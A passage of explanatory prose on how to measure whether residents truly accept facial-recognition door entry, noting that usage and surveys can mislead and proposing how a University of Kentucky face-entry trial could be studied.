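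Even A measures only how people prefer to open the door. A resident might choose the scanner over a card and still object to the landlord keeping a log or letting the police see it. Low use does not always indicate opposition either, since Du wanted to use the scanner on Xietu Road but did not.

Surveys of people who already live with face entry have a similar problem, because residents who see no point in objecting may also give favourable answers. Researchers would learn more if they also asked residents whether they could get in another way, how long that took and whether they had ever tried it.

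The University of Kentucky could run a better test. In autumn 2026, it began trying face entry at a few buildings, including two student residences, according to SmarterArticles' *Voluntary Until It Is Not* (2026). Students can choose whether to enrol, and their ID cards and phones still open the doors. The university could count how many enrol, how many of those keep using their face after the first few weeks, and how many ask it to delete their data. If it later withdrew the cards, enrolment would rise even if students' views had not changed.
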